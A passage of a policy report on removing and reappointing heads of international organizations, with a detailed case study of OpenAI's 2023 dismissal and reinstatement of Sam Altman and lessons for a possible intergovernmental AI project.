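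The IMF's Executive Board met eight times and questioned Georgieva and the WilmerHale lawyers, but did not commission its own investigation. On 11 October, 25 days after the lawyers' report was published, the Board announced that the information "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her.

European governments, including France and Germany, had backed Georgieva, while the United States and Japan wanted a closer look. Together the European members have far more votes than the United States, which holds about 16.5 per cent. Janet Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, told Georgieva after the decision that without further direct evidence there was no basis for a change of leadership. The Board gave Georgieva a second term in 2024.

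Three judges reportedly thought the evidence against Khan was inconclusive too, yet he lost his post. In both cases, a body of governments decided how much proof was enough. The IMF's directors had some reason to ask for more proof, since WilmerHale had relied largely on what staff remembered of conversations four years earlier. They also had a reason unrelated to the evidence, because dismissing Georgieva during the pandemic would have opened a contest for her post.

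### Thirty months without a sanction

Francis Gurry, an Australian, led the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which registers international patents and trademarks, from 2008 to 2020. In April 2014 one of his deputies, the American James Pooley, accused him of being behind the secret collection of staff DNA in 2008 to find the author of anonymous letters, and of later steering a computer security contract to an acquaintance's company. Gurry denied the accusations. A month later the member states confirmed him for a second six-year term.

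OIOS eventually investigated and delivered its report in February 2016. The investigators did not find enough evidence to connect Gurry with the DNA samples. They found that he had influenced the award of the contract in a way that broke the rules, and they asked the member states to consider appropriate action. For months most governments could see only an edited version of the report. The member states closed the case without a sanction in the autumn of 2016.

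People who had opposed Gurry complained of retaliation. WIPO dismissed Moncef Kateb, the president of its staff association, in 2014. Miranda Brown, a former adviser who had raised concerns, said that Gurry had forced her out. Kateb, Brown and Pooley testified before a committee of the US Congress in February 2016. WIPO disputed Kateb's and Brown's accounts. Gurry remained in charge of WIPO, where his accusers and the witnesses worked, during the two years between the complaint and the report.

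The United States pressed for action but did not get it. It had less financial influence at WIPO than in most UN bodies, because fees from companies and inventors provide more than 90 per cent of WIPO's income. The procedure was also weak. Even in 2020, Roscher found that WIPO's rules sent such a report to the chairs of its governing bodies but did not explain how member states should reach a decision on it.

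### A regional director with a boss

Takeshi Kasai, a Japanese doctor, ran the WHO's office for the Western Pacific. In late 2021 staff accused him of making racist remarks, bullying, and passing sensitive vaccine information to Japan. He denied racism and leaking information but admitted being hard on staff. The WHO's own investigators examined the complaints. Kasai went on leave in August 2022, and in March 2023 the Executive Board dismissed him after consulting the region's member states.

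The WHO's internal office could investigate Kasai because he had a superior. The office's director reported to Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus in Geneva, not to Kasai, and Tedros could put a deputy in charge of the region. The WHO had no settled procedure at the time for handling similar staff complaints about Tedros himself.

### What predicts removal

The times in the table run from the first complaint to the member states' decision, except for Georgieva.

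| Head | Investigator | What the inquiry produced | Known wishes of powerful members | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, ICC | OIOS | Evidence of misconduct, which a panel of judges doubted | France and the Netherlands for removal | 26 months | Removed |
| Claver-Carone, Inter-American Development Bank | Law firm | Evidence of a relationship and pay rises | United States for removal | About 6 months | Removed |
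| Georgieva, IMF | Law firm hired by the World Bank | Evidence of pressure on staff, which the IMF's board found inconclusive | European members for keeping her | 25 days from the lawyers' report | Kept |
| Gurry, WIPO | OIOS | Evidence of interference in one contract | United States for action | About 30 months | Kept |
| Kasai, WHO | WHO's own office | Findings of misconduct | Not public | About 17 months | Removed |

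All four executive heads were investigated by outsiders and two of them kept their posts, so using an outside investigator does not predict the result. Outsiders are still worth hiring, because a decision to keep or remove the head is hard to defend if the investigators worked for the accused. But their independence does not extend to the decision made after they hand over the report.

The strength of the evidence probably matters, though the five cases do not show this clearly. Investigators reported something damaging in every case, and the member states then decided how to interpret it. The IMF's members judged the evidence inconclusive, while the ICC's members judged comparable evidence sufficient.

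The wishes of powerful members fit the outcomes somewhat better. Claver-Carone lost the support of the largest shareholder, while Georgieva kept that of the European governments. Gurry's case is the exception, and it shows that one powerful member cannot always get its way. None of the three dismissals is known to have gone against the wishes of the largest members. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the bad findings may be why governments wanted a head removed.

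The type of misconduct may also explain who lost their posts. The three who did had faced accusations about their relationships with staff or treatment of them, while the cases against Georgieva and Gurry mainly concerned a ranking and a contract. Governments may find it harder to defend a head in public when the victims are employees who would have to go on working there. But if three dismissals had fallen at random among these five people, they would have matched this division one time in ten, and anyone who tries several explanations on so few cases will quite likely find one that fits by luck. The division is also debatable, since Gurry's accusers complained about the DNA samples and about retaliation.

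These cases are also unrepresentative. Some heads leave before member states have to decide their case. Pierre Krähenbühl, who ran the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, resigned in November 2019 while an inquiry into his management was under way. Some complaints may never get past an oversight director who reports to the accused, and those leave no public record.

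## OpenAI in 2023: a chief executive dismissed and reinstated within five days

The board of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. No court has held that it lacked the power to do so, but by the following Wednesday the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board. By contrast, José Bustani, Mauricio Claver-Carone and Karim Khan all lost their posts when governments voted to dismiss them, and Bustani stayed out of office even after a tribunal ruled in his favour. OpenAI is not an intergovernmental body, but Altman's dismissal is the best-documented attempt to remove the head of an organization that builds advanced AI.

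### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work) benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to attract investors, but capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in control, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. The directors had a duty to serve the nonprofit's mission and no duty to protect the investors' money.

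David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told a jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but here he was describing ordinary nonprofit practice.

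The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial stake in the decision. But the company depended on Microsoft, which supplied its computing power and invested $13 billion over five years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company.

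Several directors had left earlier in 2023. The six who remained were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He and the three independent directors held four of the six votes.

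### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him and that an announcement would follow shortly. In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and three more staff followed, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

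McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Senior executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission.

That weekend the board also discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

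Murati was trying to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

By Monday morning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, or at least 91 per cent, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

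Negotiations continued until late Tuesday evening in San Francisco, already Wednesday 22 November in much of the world, when OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. TRT World's *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* lists the new board: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept his seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

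### What the directors said later

The former directors explained the dismissal gradually. In December 2023 Toner said only that they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and she accused the company of trying to intimidate her into restoring Altman. She was more specific in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever the directors raised a concern, according to Fortune (2024).

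Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, produced more testimony about the dismissal. Toner said that no single incident had led to it, and that the directors had seen a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune (2026)). McCauley described repeated crises and said the board doubted that it could trust what Altman told it. OpenAI's board, like the governing bodies of treaty organizations, relied largely on the person it supervised for information about the organization.

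Murati supported part of this from her own experience. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She now runs a competing company, which is a reason for some caution about her account. Sutskever also runs one, but his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive.

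The independent directors had asked Sutskever for written evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions to remove him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks.

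OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, found serious weaknesses in the memo when she questioned Sutskever. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo repeated her second-hand claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had not checked this with the executive who had reportedly told her. The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about another executive's view of a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to that executive, Jason Kwon, and did not know whether the review had taken place. The memo named several people the board might want to question, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so.

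Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The accounts of Murati, Toner and McCauley are consistent enough to make the directors' distrust understandable, but an outside investigator could have checked the memo's claims before the directors voted, as a law firm did with the complaint against Claver-Carone.

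### Altman's account and the 2024 review

Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings. He described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He said his life would have been easier and more lucrative at Microsoft, but he returned to OpenAI because he cared about its mission and its people. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", according to DW. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that Musk's case was "character assassination".

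The company has answered some of the specific charges. In The Economist in 2024, Taylor and Summers replied to Toner that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, based on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If so, a director might reasonably not have expected a briefing. But this does not answer her broader complaint that the board often received information late or in a misleading form.

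OpenAI's new board also commissioned a review from WilmerHale, the law firm whose report had endangered Kristalina Georgieva's post at the IMF in 2021. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed former directors and executives and examined more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had neither made a full inquiry nor given Altman a chance to respond.

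The review therefore supports the legality of the decision but criticizes how the board reached it. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the accusations of dishonesty. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but a finding that Altman had to be removed would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end.

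### A trial that ended on a deadline

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded, with Microsoft's help. He sought up to $150 billion for the nonprofit and an end to the for-profit structure. According to Ruwitch (2026), he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The claim against Microsoft also failed. The jurors did not reach the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes, and they were not asked to decide whether Altman had deceived the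 2023 board. The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions, but the court did not rule on either side's account of the dismissal.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

The board did too little to explain why it dismissed Altman. Nadella, who had received no warning, testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Employees knew even less, and many first heard a detailed account from Altman's side. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, because so much of their evidence came from her.

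Giving fuller reasons might not have been enough. Publishing the memo would have prompted the questions that Eddy asked two years later, and Sutskever would have had to admit that he had not checked important claims. The board's silence was harmful, but the board also had no evidence ready that it could have defended in public.

The board also had no committed successor. Murati had complained about Altman, and the directors seem to have assumed that she would support his removal. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, according to The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster*. Toner thought Murati failed to see that her own support would have done much to legitimize it.

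Murati defended her choice in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. A deputy can want the head to behave better without wanting the head removed, so the board needed to ask her directly, before the vote, whether she would stay in the post and defend its decision. Shear had no history with the staff, and most of them were about to threaten to leave when he arrived. The merger talks with Anthropic also suggest that the directors looked for new leadership only after creating the vacancy.

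The staff letter is the clearest evidence of why the board changed its position, since OpenAI could hardly have continued without the nine-tenths of its employees who signed it. The directors did not anticipate this reaction, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

The signatures do not show that 700 people trusted Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed after supplying much of the case against him. Sutskever said he believed at the time that destroying OpenAI would not serve its mission, and others may have signed for the same reason. Refusing would also have been uncomfortable once most colleagues had signed. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board agreed to reinstate Altman before they had to decide.

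Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees stood to become rich, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. This motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares, but he was only one director, and hundreds of employees may have felt differently. Loyalty to Altman and the sale were both reasons to sign, so we cannot tell from the number of signatures which mattered more.

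Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and a large part of the staff. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They could therefore leave without losing their salaries, colleagues or access to large computers, which a group of engineers leaving an ordinary company could not expect.

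Nadella said he wanted to keep the team together and stop Altman and Brockman from going to a competitor. He had also been assuring customers that their services would continue. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella testified that if OpenAI collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear." Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a coup, but the company's actions also make sense as an attempt to protect a $13 billion investment. Microsoft did have some influence over what followed, and jurors saw messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates for the new board.

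Microsoft's offer was probably the main reason the dismissal failed, because it also weakened the board's last resort, which was to close OpenAI. Toner's reply to the executives makes some sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped dangerous work or left it to more careful people. But most of the staff were ready to do the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Even if the board kept Altman out of the nonprofit, he could still lead most of the same people at Microsoft.

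The directors lost their own positions after failing to remove Altman, who made their resignation a condition of his return (Courthouse News). He stressed in court that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed its successors, which is true, though by then it had few alternatives. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Altman conceded on a podcast in 2024 that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

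### Who can dismiss Altman now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, and Microsoft holds 27 per cent. OpenAI says the Foundation can appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time.

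Under Delaware law, a company's board normally appoints and removes the chief executive, so the power to dismiss Altman should now lie with the board of OpenAI Group. If that board refused to dismiss him, the Foundation could replace its members with people who would. Microsoft and the other shareholders do not have to approve a dismissal, but the directors must now consider shareholders' financial interests, which the nonprofit board did not have to do in 2023. The 2026 judgment did not change these powers, because the judge dismissed the lawsuit in which Musk had asked for Altman's removal.

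The second level of control is weaker than it sounds, because almost the same people sit on both boards. Courthouse News reported in May 2026 that the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and that all but one of them also formed the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Taylor chairs both boards. If the company's directors decided to keep Altman, the Foundation could overrule them only if some of them voted differently as Foundation directors. If the company's board decides by simple majority, dismissing him would take four of its seven votes, the same number as in 2023. The practical obstacles may well have grown, since investors recently valued the company at $852 billion and its employees have more to lose.

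### What a treaty body would share

An intergovernmental AI project would have no shares to sell, so its employees could not lose a fortune if the members dismissed the head. But they would probably earn much less than at a private laboratory, so a company could hire them away more easily. A dismissed head who joined such a company could still take much of the team along.

If governments lent much of the staff, fewer of them might leave with a dismissed director. A researcher on loan from a national laboratory usually has a post and a pension to return to, and would give them up by joining a private company. Governments could threaten a mass departure instead. A state that opposed the dismissal could recall its nationals the same day, whatever they thought of the director. If that state supplied a third of the engineers, the recall might do nearly as much damage as OpenAI's staff threatened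 to do.

State-owned computers would also change who has leverage. If the members owned the data centres jointly, no supplier could do what Microsoft did. But if each centre belonged to the country where it stood, a government could switch off its share or use it for a national programme that employed the dismissed head. The risk would be greatest if that government also held a copy of the model weights, because it could then continue the work much as Microsoft could have done. Companies might also keep some influence, especially if a private partner makes the chips, as AMD does in the European Future AI Initiative.

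Treaty bodies often have deputies who can take over, as ITER and Interpol did. OpenAI also had one, but she had not agreed to defend the dismissal. Members of a joint project could find that agreement harder to get if the deputy came from the dismissed head's country and expected to return there afterwards.

They might also struggle to explain a dismissal, because evidence that a head had mishandled the weights or misled members about a model's abilities could be secret, and some members might refuse to show it to others. Staff would then learn as little about the reasons as OpenAI's employees did. But the ILO Administrative Tribunal expects an impartial hearing before a dismissal, so a body under its jurisdiction would have good reason to test its evidence first, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

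A treaty body would also find it much harder to surprise its head. Four OpenAI directors could agree privately and act within a day. At treaty bodies such as CERN and the OPCW, days or weeks pass between the request for a special session and the vote. A head who knows a vote is coming can use that time to call on staff, friendly governments and suppliers. Members can use it to examine the charges and find out whether the deputy will stay. The head would still be in charge of the systems in the meantime, unless the charter let members suspend the head's access to them, a provision the project's drafters could consider.

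## One fixed term or the chance of reappointment

Company chief executives such as Sam Altman usually serve for no fixed period, so a board that loses confidence in one has to dismiss them or negotiate with them. Heads of treaty bodies normally have a fixed term, so dissatisfied members can wait for it to end. The members' influence over the head until then depends partly on whether the head can be reappointed.

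### Seven sets of rules

| Office | Length of term | Reappointment | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Director-General | Set by the Council, customarily five years | No limit in the treaty; the 2024 vacancy notice offered a single term | Convention, Article VI |
| IAEA Director General | Four years | No limit | Statute, Article VII |
| WHO Director-General | Five years | Once | Assembly's rules of procedure |
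| OPCW Director-General | Four years | Once | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII |
| UN Secretary-General | Five years | Once, by custom | General Assembly resolution of 1946 |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor | Nine years, unless members set a shorter term at the election | None | Rome Statute, Article 42 |
| European Central Bank president | Eight years | None | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 283 |

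The two treaties that forbid reappointment also set the longest terms. The central bank president serves eight years, as long as an OPCW head who is reappointed once. So in practice, these two treaties mainly remove the reappointment vote halfway through.

The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the euro area, and governments often want lower rates before an election. Its president serves a single eight-year term and, with no chance of reappointment, has less reason to oblige them. But this rule did not stop governments from bargaining over the first president's tenure. In 1998 France wanted its central bank governor, Jean-Claude Trichet, while most of the other governments wanted Wim Duisenberg of the Netherlands. Duisenberg got the post after saying that he would not serve all eight years because of his age, and Trichet replaced him in 2003.

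### What a single term protects

A director who cannot be reappointed has no second term to lose by reporting a large contributor's treaty breach or refusing a minister's candidate for a senior job. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told his staff in 2017 that he would not seek a second term because doing so might involve "bending a knee in supplication".

Heads who want another term can also use the office to campaign for it. The contracts WHO gave Board members before Hiroshi Nakajima's re-election in 1993 would have looked less suspicious if he had been ineligible. Incumbents also discourage rivals from standing. Thirteen people competed to become UN Secretary-General in 2016, but António Guterres was the only official candidate when he sought a second term in 2021, according to Devex's *The road to the 2026 UN secretary-general race begins now*.

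### What reappointment offers

When members first appoint a director, they know little about how that person will run the organization. Four or five years later, they have seen the director handle a budget, a crisis and several hundred staff. A ban on reappointment stops them from using that knowledge and may force out a good manager in the middle of a large project. CERN's Council gave Fabiola Gianotti a second term partly to avoid this.

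Refusing another term is also a fairly gentle way to part with a head. The members don't have to prove misconduct or hold a hearing, and the head can leave when the term ends. The OPCW's members could have parted with José Bustani this way in 2001, a year before they dismissed him.

Seeking members' votes can also benefit the organization, because a head who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to answer delegates' questions, meet deadlines and stay within the budget. A head who cannot be reappointed may still do these things out of professional pride, but the members have less leverage.

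### Evidence from judges

The best evidence on reappointment comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The court has one judge from each member state, who always sits when that state is accused of a violation. Until 2010 the judges served renewable six-year terms. A judge who wanted another term had to be nominated again by their own government, and so had a reason to favour it. A reform then introduced a single nine-year term, and judges already on the court could no longer be reappointed either.

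Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* (2021) shows that judges favoured their own states significantly less once a reform barred their reappointment. Earlier studies of various courts had found that judges tended to vote in line with the interests of whoever reappointed them, but these studies usually could not establish whether judges were adjusting their votes or governments were choosing people who already agreed with them. The reform helps to separate the two explanations because it changed the incentives of judges whom governments had already chosen.

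Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied the opinions that judges write in addition to the court's rulings. After the reform, judges wrote more of these opinions. More of them criticized the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy also found that judges on nonrenewable terms were more likely to treat violations as systemic problems and to advise their own states on how to fix them.

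Both studies rely on the same reform, which lengthened terms by half and also made them nonrenewable, so some of the change may have come from the longer term. Even so, the findings are good evidence that people in office behave differently when a government decides whether they get another term.

Judges are an imperfect stand-in for managers. A Strasbourg judge depended on one government for renewal, whereas an executive head usually depends on many that disagree with each other, so each has less influence over the head unless it has a veto. Researchers can count a judge's votes for and against a state, but they have no similar measure for a head who delays an awkward report. A poor head can also damage the whole organization for years, while a poor judge is only one of several on a case. The Strasbourg results support the view that single terms increase independence, but they cannot show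 whether the gain is worth the risk of having to keep a bad manager.

Research on another court supports renewal to some extent. The Court of Justice of the European Union still has renewable terms, and Hermansen and Naurin (2022), in *Shaping the bench*, found that governments consider both a judge's ideology and a judge's impact on the case law. High-impact judges were more likely to stay when the court openly gave influential positions to selected members, which let governments see who was effective. Hermansen and Naurin concluded that renewable terms encourage judges to perform and make them accountable.

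But Hermansen and Naurin theorize that governments keep judges who can move the law in the direction the government wants. Reappointment can therefore reward both competence and obedience. Secret voting did not protect judges from governments that disliked their ideology. An executive head, who signs reports and announces decisions in person, would find it even harder to hide theirs.

### How often members refuse a second term

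There seems to be no comparable study of executive heads. An organization has only one head at a time and rarely changes its term rules, so researchers have few cases to compare.

Five of the six UN Secretaries-General appointed since 1971 received a second term, according to the list of appointments in *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent research group in New York. The exception was Boutros Boutros-Ghali. In 1996, 14 of the Security Council's 15 members supported him, but the United States vetoed his reappointment (Global Issues, *Is the UN Ready for a Non-Renewable 7-YearTerm for the Secretary-General?*, 2025).

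Five renewals out of six could mean that members were satisfied, that they did not want the trouble of a search, or that the Secretaries-General had taken care not to offend any member that held a veto. The figures don't show which of these explanations is right. But like Bustani's easy renewal at the OPCW, they suggest that members should not count on a renewal vote to remove a mediocre head.

A renewal vote is much less threatening when no single state can block it. In July 2026 the General Assembly considered a second term for Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had criticized Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Israel's attacks in Gaza. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk* (2026), the United States tried to postpone the vote by a week, and Russia proposed extending his term only until 31 December. Both failed, and the Assembly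 reappointed him for four years by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. If the United States or Russia had held a veto, Türk would have lost his post.

The vote still gave Türk's opponents a chance to apply pressure. ETV Bharat's *UN Human Rights Chief Wins Second Term* (2026) reports that the American representative threatened to reassess US funding of the UN, which the US already owed nearly $4 billion. None of Türk's predecessors had served two full terms since the post was created in 1993. They left for different reasons, and one of them, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, was killed in Baghdad.

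### Seven years for the UN Secretary-General

The UN Charter does not set the length of a Secretary-General's term. In 1946 the General Assembly gave the first Secretary-General a five-year term, renewable for another five, and left itself and the Security Council free to change the term for future Secretaries-General.

In 1990 Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, two former UN officials, proposed a single seven-year term for the UN Secretary-General. They wrote that it would let the Secretary-General pursue far-reaching plans "free from undesirable pressures". A working group of member states discussed the idea from 1995, and a seven-year limit at first had strong support. The United States then opposed a second term for Boutros-Ghali, which showed why the rule mattered but made it too controversial to settle. In 1997 the group agreed only that members should consider the question before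 the next appointment.

Liechtenstein and Costa Rica tried again in 2016, but had little time before the Assembly appointed Guterres. They also met opposition within their own group of states, ACT, which campaigns for more transparency at the UN. In 2023, members of ACT and the much larger Non-Aligned Movement suggested wording in favour of a single, longer term. UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns for the change, says it learned from earlier drafts that some of the Security Council's five permanent members had the wording removed. It describes Russia and China working amicably with Britain and the United States to protect their influence over the appointment.

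The most recent attempt came in 2025, during negotiations on the rules for choosing Guterres's successor. An early draft proposed a seven-year nonrenewable term, partly so that more regions could have a turn at the post. Another proposal was a four-year term, renewable once. According to Security Council Report, which interviewed diplomats on condition of anonymity, the permanent members found neither acceptable, and negotiators dropped both early in the talks. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), without a vote on 5 September 2025. It sets out the steps of the 2026 selection but does not mention term length or reappointment.

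Three months later Ban Ki-moon, who had served two terms, asked the Security Council to support a single seven-year term. He argued that the present custom leaves Secretaries-General too reliant on the permanent members (Massoud, 2025, *Ban Ki-moon calls for single seven-year term for next UN chief*). His experience gives his view some weight, although he did not name any decision he had changed to secure his own reappointment.

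The permanent members' resistance fits Ban's argument, but it has other possible explanations. They may have been wary of keeping a poor Secretary-General for seven years, especially as the Charter has no dismissal clause. This cannot be the whole reason, because they also rejected the four-year proposal, which would have let them refuse renewal sooner. They may simply have objected to the Assembly making rules about an appointment they control.

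The members could still change the term without amending the Charter. The Security Council could recommend its candidate for a single term, though it is unclear whether a permanent member could veto that condition separately. Candidates can also volunteer to serve only one term. Ivonne Baki, one of the weaker candidates in 2026, proposed a single five-year term, arguing that it would allow hard decisions and give enough time for reform, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Such a promise is easy to break, as Yukiya Amano showed at the IAEA. The Assembly's working group is due to review the selection process again in the session that opens in September 2027, after the next Secretary-General is expected to have taken office.

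### A poor head and the next job

The main objection to a single term is that members lose the easiest way to remove a poor director, which is to decline to reappoint them. How serious this is depends on the length of the term. If the members lose confidence in a director after two years, they wait two more years to replace them under a renewable four-year term, but six under a single eight-year term. A single five-year term, like the one CERN advertised, lasts no longer than a renewable five-year term that the members decline to renew, but it also requires good directors to leave.

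The International Criminal Court shows the risk of a long term. Karim Khan's term there would have run until 2030, and members who wanted him out sooner had to go through an investigation and a removal vote because they had no renewal vote to wait for. But members should not have to wait for a renewal vote to deal with misconduct. The renewal option is more useful when a head is honest but ineffective, because members may have no grounds to dismiss that person.

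It is also harder to stop a head from thinking about the next job. Stiansen points out that governments can reward or punish judges in ways other than reappointment, such as giving loyal ones other posts. A single term may make this worse, because the head has to look for new work sooner. Rafael Grossi's campaign to become Secretary-General while running the IAEA shows that a head can care as much about the next post as about another term.

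The 1946 resolution tried to address part of this problem by asking governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General, at least immediately, a post in which confidential information from the role might embarrass other members. It also asked the Secretary-General not to accept one. The rule is only advice and sets no fixed waiting period. A charter could forbid such jobs for two years and pay the former head a salary during that time. In a joint AI project, the ban would have to cover jobs at private AI companies as well as governments, since a company could offer the head far more money than any ministry.

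### Reviews, competitions and short extensions

Some of the compromises keep a vote on a second term but make reappointment less automatic. Members can require the incumbent to compete with other candidates, as CERN did in 2019. UNA-UK reports that the General Assembly's 2023 resolution also calls for a full selection process when a Secretary-General seeks a second term.

Another compromise is a long single term with a review in the middle. Suppose that in a project with seven members, reappointing a head and ending a term early both need five votes. Under a renewable term, three members can end the head's tenure by refusing to support another term. Under an eight-year term with a review after four, removing the head takes five votes, so three members can keep the head in office. The review protects a head from a small hostile group but also lets a few allies save a bad one. If ending the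 term took only four votes, each side would need a majority to get its way.

A midpoint vote would still give the head a reason to please members in the fourth year. It might also be harder to defend legally than a refusal to renew, because the ILO Administrative Tribunal might treat an unexplained vote against the head as an unlawful dismissal like Bustani's. Both problems would be smaller if the members set the head's goals at the start and asked outside assessors, like those who review ITER's management, to judge whether the head had met them.

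Members may also need a short extension when they cannot agree on a successor. In 1966 the UN extended U Thant's first term by almost two months while it settled whether he would serve another. Security Council Report warned that members would need to present any extension for Guterres as temporary so that it did not look like a third term. A charter with a single term could allow one extension of up to three months, which is long enough to prevent a gap but too short for a head to campaign for.

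## What charters say about dismissal

Members vote on reappointing an executive head only when a term is ending. To remove the head sooner, they need a dismissal clause in the treaty or, if it has none, an argument that they can dismiss the head without one.

### Three kinds of charter

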